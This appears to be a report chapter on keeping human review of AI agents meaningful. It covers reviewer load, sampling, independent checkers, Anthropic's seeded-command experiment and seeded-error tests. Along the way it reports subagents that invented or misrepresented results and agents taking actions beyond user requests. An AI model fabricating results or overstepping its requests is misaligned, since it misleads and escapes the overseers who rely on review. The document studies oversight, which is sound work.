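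Software also cannot decide which results deserve attention. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some manuscripts are also nearly unreadable. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor.

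Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That seems right, and the same approach would suit other work. If an agent delivers 50 findings, each should be labeled with the strongest check it has passed, so that nobody mistakes a summary a colleague skimmed for a result she reproduced.

### Two reviewers may be no better than one

An organisation that doubts its reviewer may add a second. Suppose each catches 60% of errors. If they work independently, both miss an error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so together they catch 84%. If the second simply defers to the first, they still catch 60%, and the organisation pays a second salary without catching more errors.

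The chance that at least one of the two reviewers catches an error is 0.6 + 0.4 × q, where q is the second reviewer's chance of catching an error that the first has missed. This chance is 0.6 if the second reviewer judges independently and zero if they defer completely to the first.

Two reviewers who never speak to each other can still catch fewer than 84% of errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% of all errors. Together they catch 99% of the easy errors but only 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall.

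In the payments example, the expected loss on a payment to a new account was $100, and a check cost about $14, including the cost of sound payments that a reviewer rejects by mistake. A fully independent second reviewer prevents another $24 of loss per payment, well above the cost of her check. At 75% she prevents $15, barely more than her check costs. If she defers to the first reviewer, the company loses the cost of her time.

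The best way to catch errors that are hard to detect is to have reviewers check different evidence. In the table of roles, one reviewer examines the payment and the other phones the supplier. A good forgery may fool both reviewers if they only read the invoice, but the supplier can confirm the correct account number. The second reviewer should also write down her finding before she sees the first reviewer's, so that she doesn't simply approve it.

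### When a second AI system is an independent check

A second AI system adds little as a checker if it makes the same mistakes as the first, even if it is cheap and can run continuously. A checking model that reads a forged invoice will probably accept the forged account number, whichever company built the model. A short program with no AI will catch the forged number by comparing it with the supplier register.

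Agreement between two systems can mislead. Jarmak gives the extreme case of two automated graders that pass everything, so they always agree, but their agreement is no evidence of the work's quality. In a less extreme case, two graders both pass 85 items out of 100, both fail 5, and disagree on 10. They agree on 90% of the items, but graders who each pass 90% of items at random would agree on 82%.

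Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to AI reviewers. One reviewer saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. Over about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers the experts flatly rejected, and listed the fatal problems alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

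Because both papers were bad, the researchers can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. An organisation that wants to rely on such a reviewer also has to test it on sound work.

AI checks did help with the tasks that each main agent delegated to subagents. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check subagents' work, caught all five. Such checks are worth having even within a single system, but they don't protect against a mistake in the main agent's own plan.

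A second AI system is an independent check to the extent that its errors have different causes. It should start without the first system's reasoning, use different sources of evidence, and preferably come from another provider. Even then, its verdict is usually only a reason to look more closely. When the mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, the response described the result as "a serious hallucination". That may be correct, but only an expert or a formal check could settle it.

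### Amazon's sign-off rule

Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes to its code. The rule is attractive because senior engineers usually have the authority to refuse a change and remember earlier outages. They may also know that a harmless-looking edit affects a service that several others depend on.

Seniority doesn't give an engineer the time to read an agent's change, or evidence from outside the agent's run. If the agent wrote both the code and its tests, the tests may pass because both rest on the same misunderstanding. A senior engineer may also know less about the affected service than a junior engineer who has worked on it for three months. The reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were valuable because they knew the exact question, and seniority would have been a poor substitute for that knowledge.

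The rule could even make checking worse if each person relies on the other. Suppose a developer who would catch 60% of errors alone catches only 30% because a senior engineer will also review the change. The senior engineer trusts the developer and catches 40%. Even if their errors are independent, together they catch 58%, slightly less than the developer would have caught alone.

The rule is also hard to reconcile with the warning from Amazon's own Eric Brandwine about people who approve agents' actions all day. The two are compatible only if senior engineers review few changes, and whether that is feasible depends on how much work agents produce.

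A better rule would specify what evidence a signature requires. The developer would check the change first and record what she tested. The person who signs would know the affected service, run at least one test that the agent did not write, and note which parts she had not examined. A senior engineer will often sign changes that could bring down several services, while the junior engineer who has to maintain one team's reporting tool may well sign changes to it.

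## Matching the volume of proposals to the reviewers

Even a well-chosen reviewer can't check proposals properly if too many reach her. An organisation can find out whether its reviewers have enough time by comparing the minutes they need with the minutes they have:

load = (proposals per day × minutes per proper review) / reviewer minutes available per day.

In the constructed payments example, suppose a proper review takes four minutes. The agent's 400 proposals then need 1,600 minutes of review a day. The two reviewers have five hours each, or 600 minutes in all, so the load is 2.67.

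If the reviewers take the full four minutes per payment, they finish 150 a day and leave another 250 waiting. After a week the backlog is 1,250, which is more than eight days' work. If they finish all 400 each day, they can spend only 90 seconds on each. The second seems more likely, because suppliers complain about late payments at once, while a missed error may surface months later or never.

The company should estimate the minutes per review by timing some careful reviews when nothing else is waiting. If it instead used the 90 seconds that its hurried reviewers now take, the formula would give a load of exactly 1, and the workload would seem to fit the time available.

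### Why queues grow before the load reaches 1

A load just below 1 is still too high, because proposals arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than others. A busy half hour leaves a backlog, and reviewers can't prevent it by working ahead during a quiet one, because the proposals haven't arrived yet. The closer the load is to 1, the less spare time reviewers have to clear the backlog.

Under the usual textbook assumptions (random arrivals, highly variable review times, and two reviewers who share one queue), the average wait before a review starts is

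minutes per review × load² / (1 − load²).

With four-minute reviews, the long-run average wait is about 1 minute at a load of 0.5, 7 minutes at 0.8, 17 at 0.9 and 37 at 0.95. At 0.99 it is more than three hours, though a five-hour working day would end before the queue settled at that average. Even at a modest load, some proposals would wait for hours if the agent submitted the whole day's proposals at nine in the morning.

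Spare time also lets reviewers catch up after an absence. At a load of 0.8, the two reviewers need 480 minutes a day for their work. If one is ill for a day, the other has only 300 minutes, so 180 minutes of work carry over. When both are back, they have 120 spare minutes a day and clear the backlog in a day and a half. At a load of 0.95, catching up after the same absence would take nine days.

Rejected proposals can add to the load if the agent corrects and resubmits them. If a fifth of all reviewed proposals, including resubmissions, come back, a load of 0.8 becomes 1. Jarmak describes a similar problem in systems that run many agents, where unrestricted retries add work when capacity has fallen. The payments company could allow one resubmission and, if that is rejected too, have a person process the invoice by hand.

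### Reviewing the largest payments and a sample of the rest

The company can reduce the load to 0.8 by reviewing only 120 payments a day: the 60 largest and a random 60 of the other 340. At four minutes each, these reviews take 480 minutes. Software compares the remaining 280 payments with the orders and the supplier register, and they then go out without anyone opening them. Until now every payment needed a reviewer's acceptance, so the finance manager has to authorise this change explicitly.

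The plan leaves little time for the phone calls about new bank accounts. Twenty twelve-minute calls would take 240 minutes and raise the load to as much as 1.2. The company could halve both groups to 30 payments or, as the figures below assume, have a colleague make the calls.

Reviewing the largest payments limits the loss from any single mistake. The random sample prevents few losses directly. By the earlier estimate, a careful review of a routine payment prevents an expected loss of 48 cents, but four minutes of a reviewer's time cost $3.33. The 60 sampled reviews therefore cost $200 a day and prevent about $29 of losses. The other $171 buys information about the 280 payments that nobody opens. The sample may also deter fraud, since someone who sends ten small forged invoices in one day faces an 86% chance that a reviewer will open at least one.

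Sampling is less suitable for significant decisions about people, because the ICO's draft guidance does not accept spot checks as meaningful human involvement.

### What a clean sample shows

If the reviewers check a random 60 of the day's 340 payments and find no errors, the error rate among all 340 could still be as high as about 5%. This is a 95% confidence bound, from the same 3/n rule that applies to an agent's track record. If 15 of the 340 payments were bad, a random 60 would include none of them about one day in 20.

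After 20 working days without an error, the sample is 1,200 payments and the bound is about 0.25%. Up to 14 of the 5,600 payments that nobody opened could still be bad. A single error in the 1,200 would raise the bound to about 0.4%. To confirm the error rate of one in 5,000 assumed for routine payments in the earlier calculation, the reviewers would need 15,000 checks without an error, which would take 250 working days.

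These bounds hold only if the sample is random. Software should draw it after the agent has submitted its proposals, because reviewers who choose the sample themselves may favor short invoices. The result also applies only to the group the sample came from, so it doesn't cover invoices that the agent left out.

The company also can't estimate the overall error rate by adding the two groups together. Suppose reviewers find two errors among the 60 largest payments and none in the random 60. Two in 120 is 1.7%, but the 60 largest are only 15% of the 400 payments, so the best estimate for all 400 is 0.5%. Jarmak likewise notes that a sample that deliberately includes more of the rare cases needs reweighting.

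The error rate must also stay constant. If the provider replaced the model after 15 days, only the last 300 checks would apply to the new one, and the bound on its error rate would be 1%. The assumption also fails if a fraudster sends all his invoices on one afternoon.

The bounds also assume that reviewers recognise every bad payment they open. If they detect only a share d of those, the bound rises to about 3/(n × d).

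| Detection rate | Highest plausible error rate after 60 clean checks | After 1,200 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 80% | 6% | 0.31% |
| 54%, as in the third Magentic-UI study | 9% | 0.46% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 36% | 1.8% |

A reviewer who approves everything never finds an error, so her approvals put no upper limit on the error rate. The company needs to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch before it can draw conclusions from its sample.

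It also needs to decide beforehand what happens if the sample contains an error. The reviewers could use their 120 spare minutes to open 30 more payments that resemble the bad one, and the operator could hold the rest until they finish.

### Slower agents, more reviewers or fewer proposals

Sampling is one of several ways to reduce the review load. The table shows what each of the others would require in the payments example.

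| Remedy | What brings the load to about 0.8 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the agent | A limit of 120 proposals a day | The other 280 invoices still need paying |
| Adding reviewers | Seven reviewers instead of two | About $1,250 a day in extra wages |
| Automated first checks | Software clears 280 payments alone, or shortens each review to 72 seconds | Software misses errors that its rules do not cover |
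| Refusing or combining low-value proposals | 280 fewer proposals a day | The company owes most of these payments |

Slowing the agent lets people keep reviewing everything it proposes. But suppliers will still send 400 invoices a day, so the backlog only shifts from proposals awaiting review to invoices awaiting processing. A slower pace suits work that nobody is waiting for, such as tidying old code.

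With five more reviewers, the company could check every payment properly. But by the earlier estimate, reviewing the 280 payments that the sample leaves out would prevent only about $134 of losses a day. The company should hire reviewers for cases where a check prevents more in losses than it costs, such as payments to new accounts.

Automated checks can take over exact comparisons, but they are unlikely to shorten every human review to 72 seconds, because somebody still has to read the invoice and judge whether the company needed what it bought.

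Proposals are hard to refuse when each one is to pay a debt, although a supplier who sends 20 small invoices a month could agree to a single payment. Optional work is much easier to refuse. For example, a software team loses very little by refusing cosmetic changes from its agents.

For this company, it is probably best to have software compare every payment with the records and have people review the largest payments and a sample of the rest. Refusing proposals deserves more attention when agents generate their own work.

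### Setting a capacity limit

The volume of proposals can gradually rise again whichever remedy a company chooses. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum sustainable review load per reviewer, per risk tier and per period in their August 2026 report, prepared at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government. They say that if the load exceeds this limit, the system must slow the work down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The report is not government policy and gives no numerical limit.

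A company can work out its own review limits. In the payments example, each reviewer has 300 minutes a day. At a load of 0.8, she can use 240 of them, which is enough for 60 ordinary reviews or 20 phone checks. Each risk tier needs a separate limit because 60 phone checks would take twelve hours. If tests show that reviewers detect fewer errors late in a long session, the limits should be lower.

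Reid and colleagues would also track the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time a reviewer spends on each case, how often she escalates and overrides, and the share of seeded errors she catches. The company needs to read these figures together, since a queue may be short because the reviewer spends only 90 seconds on each case.

They warn that reviewers can be overloaded, without anyone noticing, long before a particular failure gets past them. The harness should therefore enforce the limit by holding the 61st case until the next day. Otherwise a reviewer with suppliers on the phone will probably work faster. The finance manager could still raise the limit on a busy day, but she should have to record that she did so and why.

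They also recommend keeping a proportion of decisions for people to make themselves, so that reviewers stay engaged and keep the skills they need. This uses some of the reviewers' capacity. If the reviewers processed ten invoices a day from scratch at six minutes each, they would use half of their 120 spare minutes. That seems worth the time, since someone who has not handled an invoice for a year may no longer recognise an odd one.

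### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company where the volume of pull requests outgrew the reviewers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI use itself.

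The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a proper review probably took longer.

| Share of pull requests | Before the rise | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
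| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| The company merged it | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Waiting times changed much as queueing theory would suggest. Among merged pull requests that drew a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the rise, 114 at the peak and still about 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times fell again, mainly because more of the work bypassed careful human review.

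He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Managers could easily conclude from these figures that review had not gotten worse.

The merge rate can't support that conclusion because lenient reviewers merge more. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge, but they include only problems that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Even if the share of pull requests that fail stays constant, the number of failures rises as the total grows. At the usage level of April 2026, developers made about 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

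A company cannot tell whether review has got worse from the number of errors that reach users, even if it counts them perfectly. If 5% of changes contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 2% of changes go out with an error. If better tools then reduce the share of changes with an error to 2.5%, but hurried reviewers catch only 20% of them, 2% of changes still go out with an error. The company would notice the decline in review only when the tools next made more mistakes.

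Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, faster than pull requests overall, but the data do not show whether the bugs were old or new. Reassuringly, developers who submitted an AI-authored pull request opened more bug fixes over the next two weeks, but also about as many additional new features. The researchers conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality but that they cannot rule out problems that emerge more slowly, which seems right. Their company also paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new code repositories, so other companies may see smaller gains.

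Silent approval may have done less harm than it appears, because code review has never been mainly about finding errors. Farrag and Saber cite two older studies, each at a single company, in which only about 15% of review comments concerned possible defects. But they also cite research on three open-source projects in which components had more defects after release if few reviewers had participated in reviewing their changes. Together, these studies suggest that a missing comment is some evidence of a missed bug, though weak evidence.

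Evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged open-source pull requests written by people with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents merged faster than those from people but drew more comments on average. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that human review comments per line of code fell in leading open-source AI projects. These findings can all be true, because the average number of comments can rise while most pull requests get none, and a pull request that is twice as long and has 20% more comments has 40% fewer per line.

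### Much more code, a few more releases

If review limits what a team can deliver, faster agents should increase finished work far less than they increase proposals. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Commits (recorded sets of code changes) rose by 180% with all three generations of tools. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by 30%.

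The 180% and 30% figures are not quite comparable. The first includes agents that work alone on an assigned task, and the second leaves them out because they cannot publish a release. Excluding these agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%.

The researchers attribute the gap to human work that AI does not replace, such as reviewing changes and launching products. If a feature takes six hours to write and four to review and release, a team whose agent writes it instantly can still deliver at most 2.5 times as many features. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, though they call their model highly stylised.

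They did not measure how long reviewers took, so other explanations remain possible. A team that publishes once a month may put more changes into each release, so counting releases would understate its progress. Some of the additional code may also have been of little use. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If good work is waiting for review, the company should move people to reviewing. Demirer recommends something similar in Eastwood's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, where he suggests shifting resources to merging, releasing and maintaining software. If much of the waiting work is useless, the company should refuse it earlier, because more reviewers would only approve it faster. A manager could find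 out by picking 50 waiting proposals at random and asking the intended users whether they want them.

### The responsibility vacuum

When the volume of proposals is high enough, it can become unclear whether anyone is responsible for a particular decision. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that responsibility for a decision requires both authority and capacity. Capacity means being able to work out what the decision rests on and how it could go wrong in the time available. They use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where a decision takes effect and nobody had both authority and capacity.

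Their argument compares how fast agents generate decisions with how fast a person can properly verify them. Adding agents increases the number of decisions but not the hours a reviewer has. Beyond some ratio, reviewers still have the authority to approve decisions but no longer have time to understand each one, so they rely on substitutes such as passing automated tests.

They say this follows under five conditions:

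- agents can produce more decisions than any fixed number of people can verify;
- each decision needs a person's formal approval;
- nobody owns the decisions as a batch;
- the organisation values speed over careful checking;
- authority attaches to single decisions.

Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data and deliberately give no measurable definition of proper verification. The payments example meets all five conditions before the company introduces sampling, so it can show what the argument implies. With 90 seconds per payment, a reviewer may have no time to open both the invoice and the order, and all 400 decisions could fall into the vacuum. If the reviewers instead checked 150 payments properly and approved the other 250 without proper checks, the vacuum would cover 62.5% of the decisions, and somebody would have actually decided the rest.

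The figures from He and colleagues fit this second account better. Reviewers commented on as many pull requests as before and approved the additional ones without comment. This supports the claim that human capacity is limited, but it fits less well with Romanchuk and Bondar's claim that verification collapses at a threshold, because the share of pull requests with a human comment only roughly halved when the load doubled. However, the data come from one company, and reviewers who approved without comment may still have read the code carefully.

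Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that more automated checks make matters worse, because busy reviewers look at the ticks and stop reading the work. Automated review rose at He's company while human review fell, but growing volume could have caused both. The claim seems too general. If software reliably compares account numbers, reviewers can stop comparing them and spend the time checking whether the goods arrived. But they may wrongly assume that the tick covers the goods too. A company can look for this by measuring whether reviewers catch fewer errors of the kinds the software does not check.

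They see three options. The organisation can limit the agents' output to what people can verify, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems, or accept liability for the results of letting the system decide. They consider better tools and training insufficient because these only postpone the point at which the volume exceeds the reviewers' capacity.

Making someone responsible for the batch works reasonably well for the 280 payments that nobody opens. The finance manager cannot know each payment, but she can understand the rule that released them, the largest sum any of them can involve and the error rate the sample allows. She has the authority to set that rule and the ability to judge it. This is not enough for large or irreversible payments, because a person still has to understand the individual case.

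Romanchuk and Bondar go too far when they conclude that responsibility becomes undefined. Nobody may have understood a particular forged invoice, but someone decided to run an agent that makes 400 proposals a day with two reviewers. Like Amazon's owner of many agents, that person is accountable for the decision. She is harder to excuse because she could have used the load formula to calculate the load of 2.67 in advance.

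An organisation can also test whether anybody has the capacity. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. Somebody on the team would have to thoroughly understand the design and what the code does, though no single person would have to understand everything. A team that failed would stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until it had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit's permission to release would be suspended.

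Such audits need few hours because they cover only a sample. They are still a proposal, and they test understanding after the fact. A team that explains its system well in an audit might still have approved a serious error two days earlier, when 40 other changes were waiting.

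## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

Someone has to show reviewers a known error to find out whether they would notice one on a busy day. Anthropic did this on a large scale before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

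Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In auto mode, a classifier examines each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate stayed flat in longer sessions.

Adding the testers' judgement to the automated check would have stopped hardly any more commands. The testers rejected only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the check let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

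Anthropic's data on real use are consistent with the experiment. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that caused production-level harm and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

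Chance can't explain such a low detection rate, since the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 16%. Other doubts are more serious. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run for hours without waiting for anyone. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own database is at stake. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

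Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode blocked in the experiment. A check that blocked every command would have caught every dangerous one. The company still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

People did much better in an independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

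Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain language, and 39% of the actions were unwanted, which gave people a reason to stay alert. Some participants may also have knowingly approved an unrequested action because they liked it, such as the call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. They blocked 68% of the other unwanted actions. The study has a single author and had no ethics review, though Yan registered the main analysis in advance. Neither 14% nor 60% is a detection rate that applies to people in general, so a company has to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

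### How review becomes nominal

The evidence on why people stop checking is uneven. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most writing on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. Some of the best-known findings also predate AI agents.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies of automation bias in which professional pilots failed to act on problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without cross-checking. Error rates were around 55% even when the pilots could have checked the information they needed.

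Similar evidence now exists for agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered plausible but faulty code. The faulty code passed the tests supplied with the task, but the researchers had warned participants that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

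Habituation means that people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it. The main evidence for it with agents is that the share of Anthropic's testers who caught the command fell from 17% early in a session to 5% later. This agrees with older research on browser warnings and security dialogues, which Salerno, Gao and colleagues cite in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A tool that turns ten approvals in a row into a standing permission could therefore grant that permission because the user was tired. But habituation can't fully explain the misses, because 83% of the testers missed the command even early in a session.

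Reviewers have little reason to expect an error when errors are rare. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single uneventful task apparently made them relax. However, the numbers are small, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%). The study also didn't vary how often defects occurred, so it is only indirect evidence about rarity.

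A reviewer can have too little time for a case because of a heavy workload or, even on a quiet day, a deadline. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that time pressure affects how closely they look. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The study involved agents, but it doesn't prove that haste caused the misses, because someone who finds a defect also needs time to repair it.

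Reviewers could plausibly lose their skill, because checking work takes expertise and people keep their expertise by doing the work. The World Economic Forum article asks when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts loses the ability to sense a strategic omission. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of AI. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people relied more over time on AI assistance that gave direct answers, and then had more trouble detecting even obvious errors.

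Dissanayake and colleagues studied coding agents and found that beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Skill evidently helps, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better or worse than others, so the study doesn't show that using agents erodes skill.

Penalties for delay have the least experimental support. Spatola argues that people become worse at detecting errors when the drawbacks of questioning a system seem to outweigh the benefits. For example, a reviewer might think a payment has a 5% chance of being bad. If suppliers complain about half of the sound payments she holds, and someone traces one in ten of the bad payments she approves back to her, then holding this payment brings a 47.5% chance of a complaint, while approving it brings a 0.5% chance of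 blame.

Warning people about the dangers of agents may not be enough to make them review actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about such problems probably doesn't itself make people careless.

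### Why an approval rate proves little

Excellent and worthless review can produce the same approval rate, which a company might look at first because its software already records it. Suppose Maria and Tom each review 1,000 proposals, ten of which are dangerous, and each rejects 30. Both have a 97% approval rate, even if Maria rejected all ten dangerous proposals and Tom approved them all.

| | Maria | Tom |
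|---|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals rejected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 0% |

Anthropic's users also approve 97% of permission prompts. We can't tell from that figure alone whether they review like Maria or like Tom, so the experiment was necessary.

A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a rate of 93%. By August, users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands that deserved rejection. Users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands, but this isn't a detection rate either, since users can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

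An approval rate can show that review is poor, but only if the company knows roughly how many proposals are bad. If 5% are bad and reviewers reject 1% of all proposals, they catch at most a fifth of the bad ones, even if every rejection is correct.

### How to run a test with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places among real proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, proposes that firms seed errors periodically and intercept the wrong actions before they take effect. Under the draft, if logs consistently show reflexive approval, the firm must reclassify the agent from one whose material actions all get a person's approval to one that handles the whole task and only asks for help, even if the settings require that approval.

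In the constructed payments example, the test could work like this:

1. Someone outside the review team writes the errors, such as a changed bank account, a duplicate invoice or an amount with two digits swapped.
2. The head of IT security sets the gateway to the bank to block every seeded payment, whatever the reviewers decide. She then approves a few herself to confirm that the block works.
3. Software inserts the errors at random times among the real proposals and in the same format.
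4. The reviewers decide as usual, while the software records each decision, how long it took and what the reviewer changed.
5. Soon afterwards, someone tells the reviewers which payments were seeded and removes them from the company's books and from the agent's history.

The second step matters because Deng and colleagues found office workflows that carried out an action after a person had rejected it. If a workflow has this fault, a test could send real money to an invented account even if the reviewer rejects the payment.

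Showing reviewers their results may help them improve. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. No group continued without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

The company should test reviewers on each kind of proposal separately, because a reviewer who checks invoices carefully may still approve a request to give the agent a new tool without checking it closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. These answers are self-reported, so they may understate the problem.

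The test should also cover errors of omission. Someone could withhold an invoice from the agent and see whether the operator finds it in the weekly list of unpaid invoices.

### Review time, edits and repeat review

Seeded errors have to be infrequent, so the company also needs measures it can collect every day. One is review time, which can reveal reviews that were too short to be real. A reviewer who approves a four-page invoice in three seconds hasn't read it. Taking four minutes doesn't prove that she read it, though, because she may have been on the phone.

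Edits are good evidence of attention if they correct something that matters. A reviewer who fixes a wrong cost centre has evidently looked at the invoice, but one who only adds a comma may not have compared the account numbers. Rejections need a follow-up to check whether the proposal was bad, because a reviewer can look diligent, like Tom, by rejecting 30 sound payments.

On-screen activity is a poor measure of whether reviewers are catching errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who resolved a hidden defect spent 62% of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Reviewers were almost equally confident whether or not they had resolved the defect. But they tended to rate their checking as more thorough than usual for them when they had resolved one, so asking reviewers how thoroughly they checked is more useful than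 asking how confident they are.

In repeat review, a colleague checks a random sample of accepted proposals without seeing the original reviewer's notes. This can find real errors that nobody thought to seed. Suppose the payments reviewers open 2,400 payments in a month and correctly reject 12 bad ones. The colleague checks 300 of the 2,388 they accepted and finds one bad payment. This suggests that they accepted about eight bad payments in total, so they caught about 12 out of 20, or 60%.

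Finding one more or one fewer error would change the estimate a lot. It would be 43% if the colleague had found two bad payments and 100% if she had found none. She may also miss errors herself, which would make the original review look better than it was. Repeat review is therefore most useful for discovering new kinds of error, while seeded errors are better for measuring how often reviewers catch the kinds the company already knows.

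### What 12 out of 20 means

Suppose the reviewers catch 12 of 20 seeded errors. The best estimate of their detection rate is again 60%, but 20 cases are too few to be precise. A common way to calculate a 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96. With p = 0.6 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%.

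Even this wide interval is enough to answer some questions. On the earlier figures, checking a payment to a new account saves more than it costs if reviewers catch more than about 14% of errors. The test supports keeping the check, provided the seeded errors resemble real ones. It also gives the company good reason to doubt its assumption that a careful reviewer catches 80% of errors.

A test with 20 seeded errors can't settle whether a change has helped. If reviewers caught 12 errors in one test and 14 in the next, their detection rate would rise from 60% to 70%, but the 95% confidence interval for the second result would run from about 48% to 85%, and most of it would overlap with the first. Even with 100 seeded errors, the interval for a 60% detection rate would run from about 50% to 69%.

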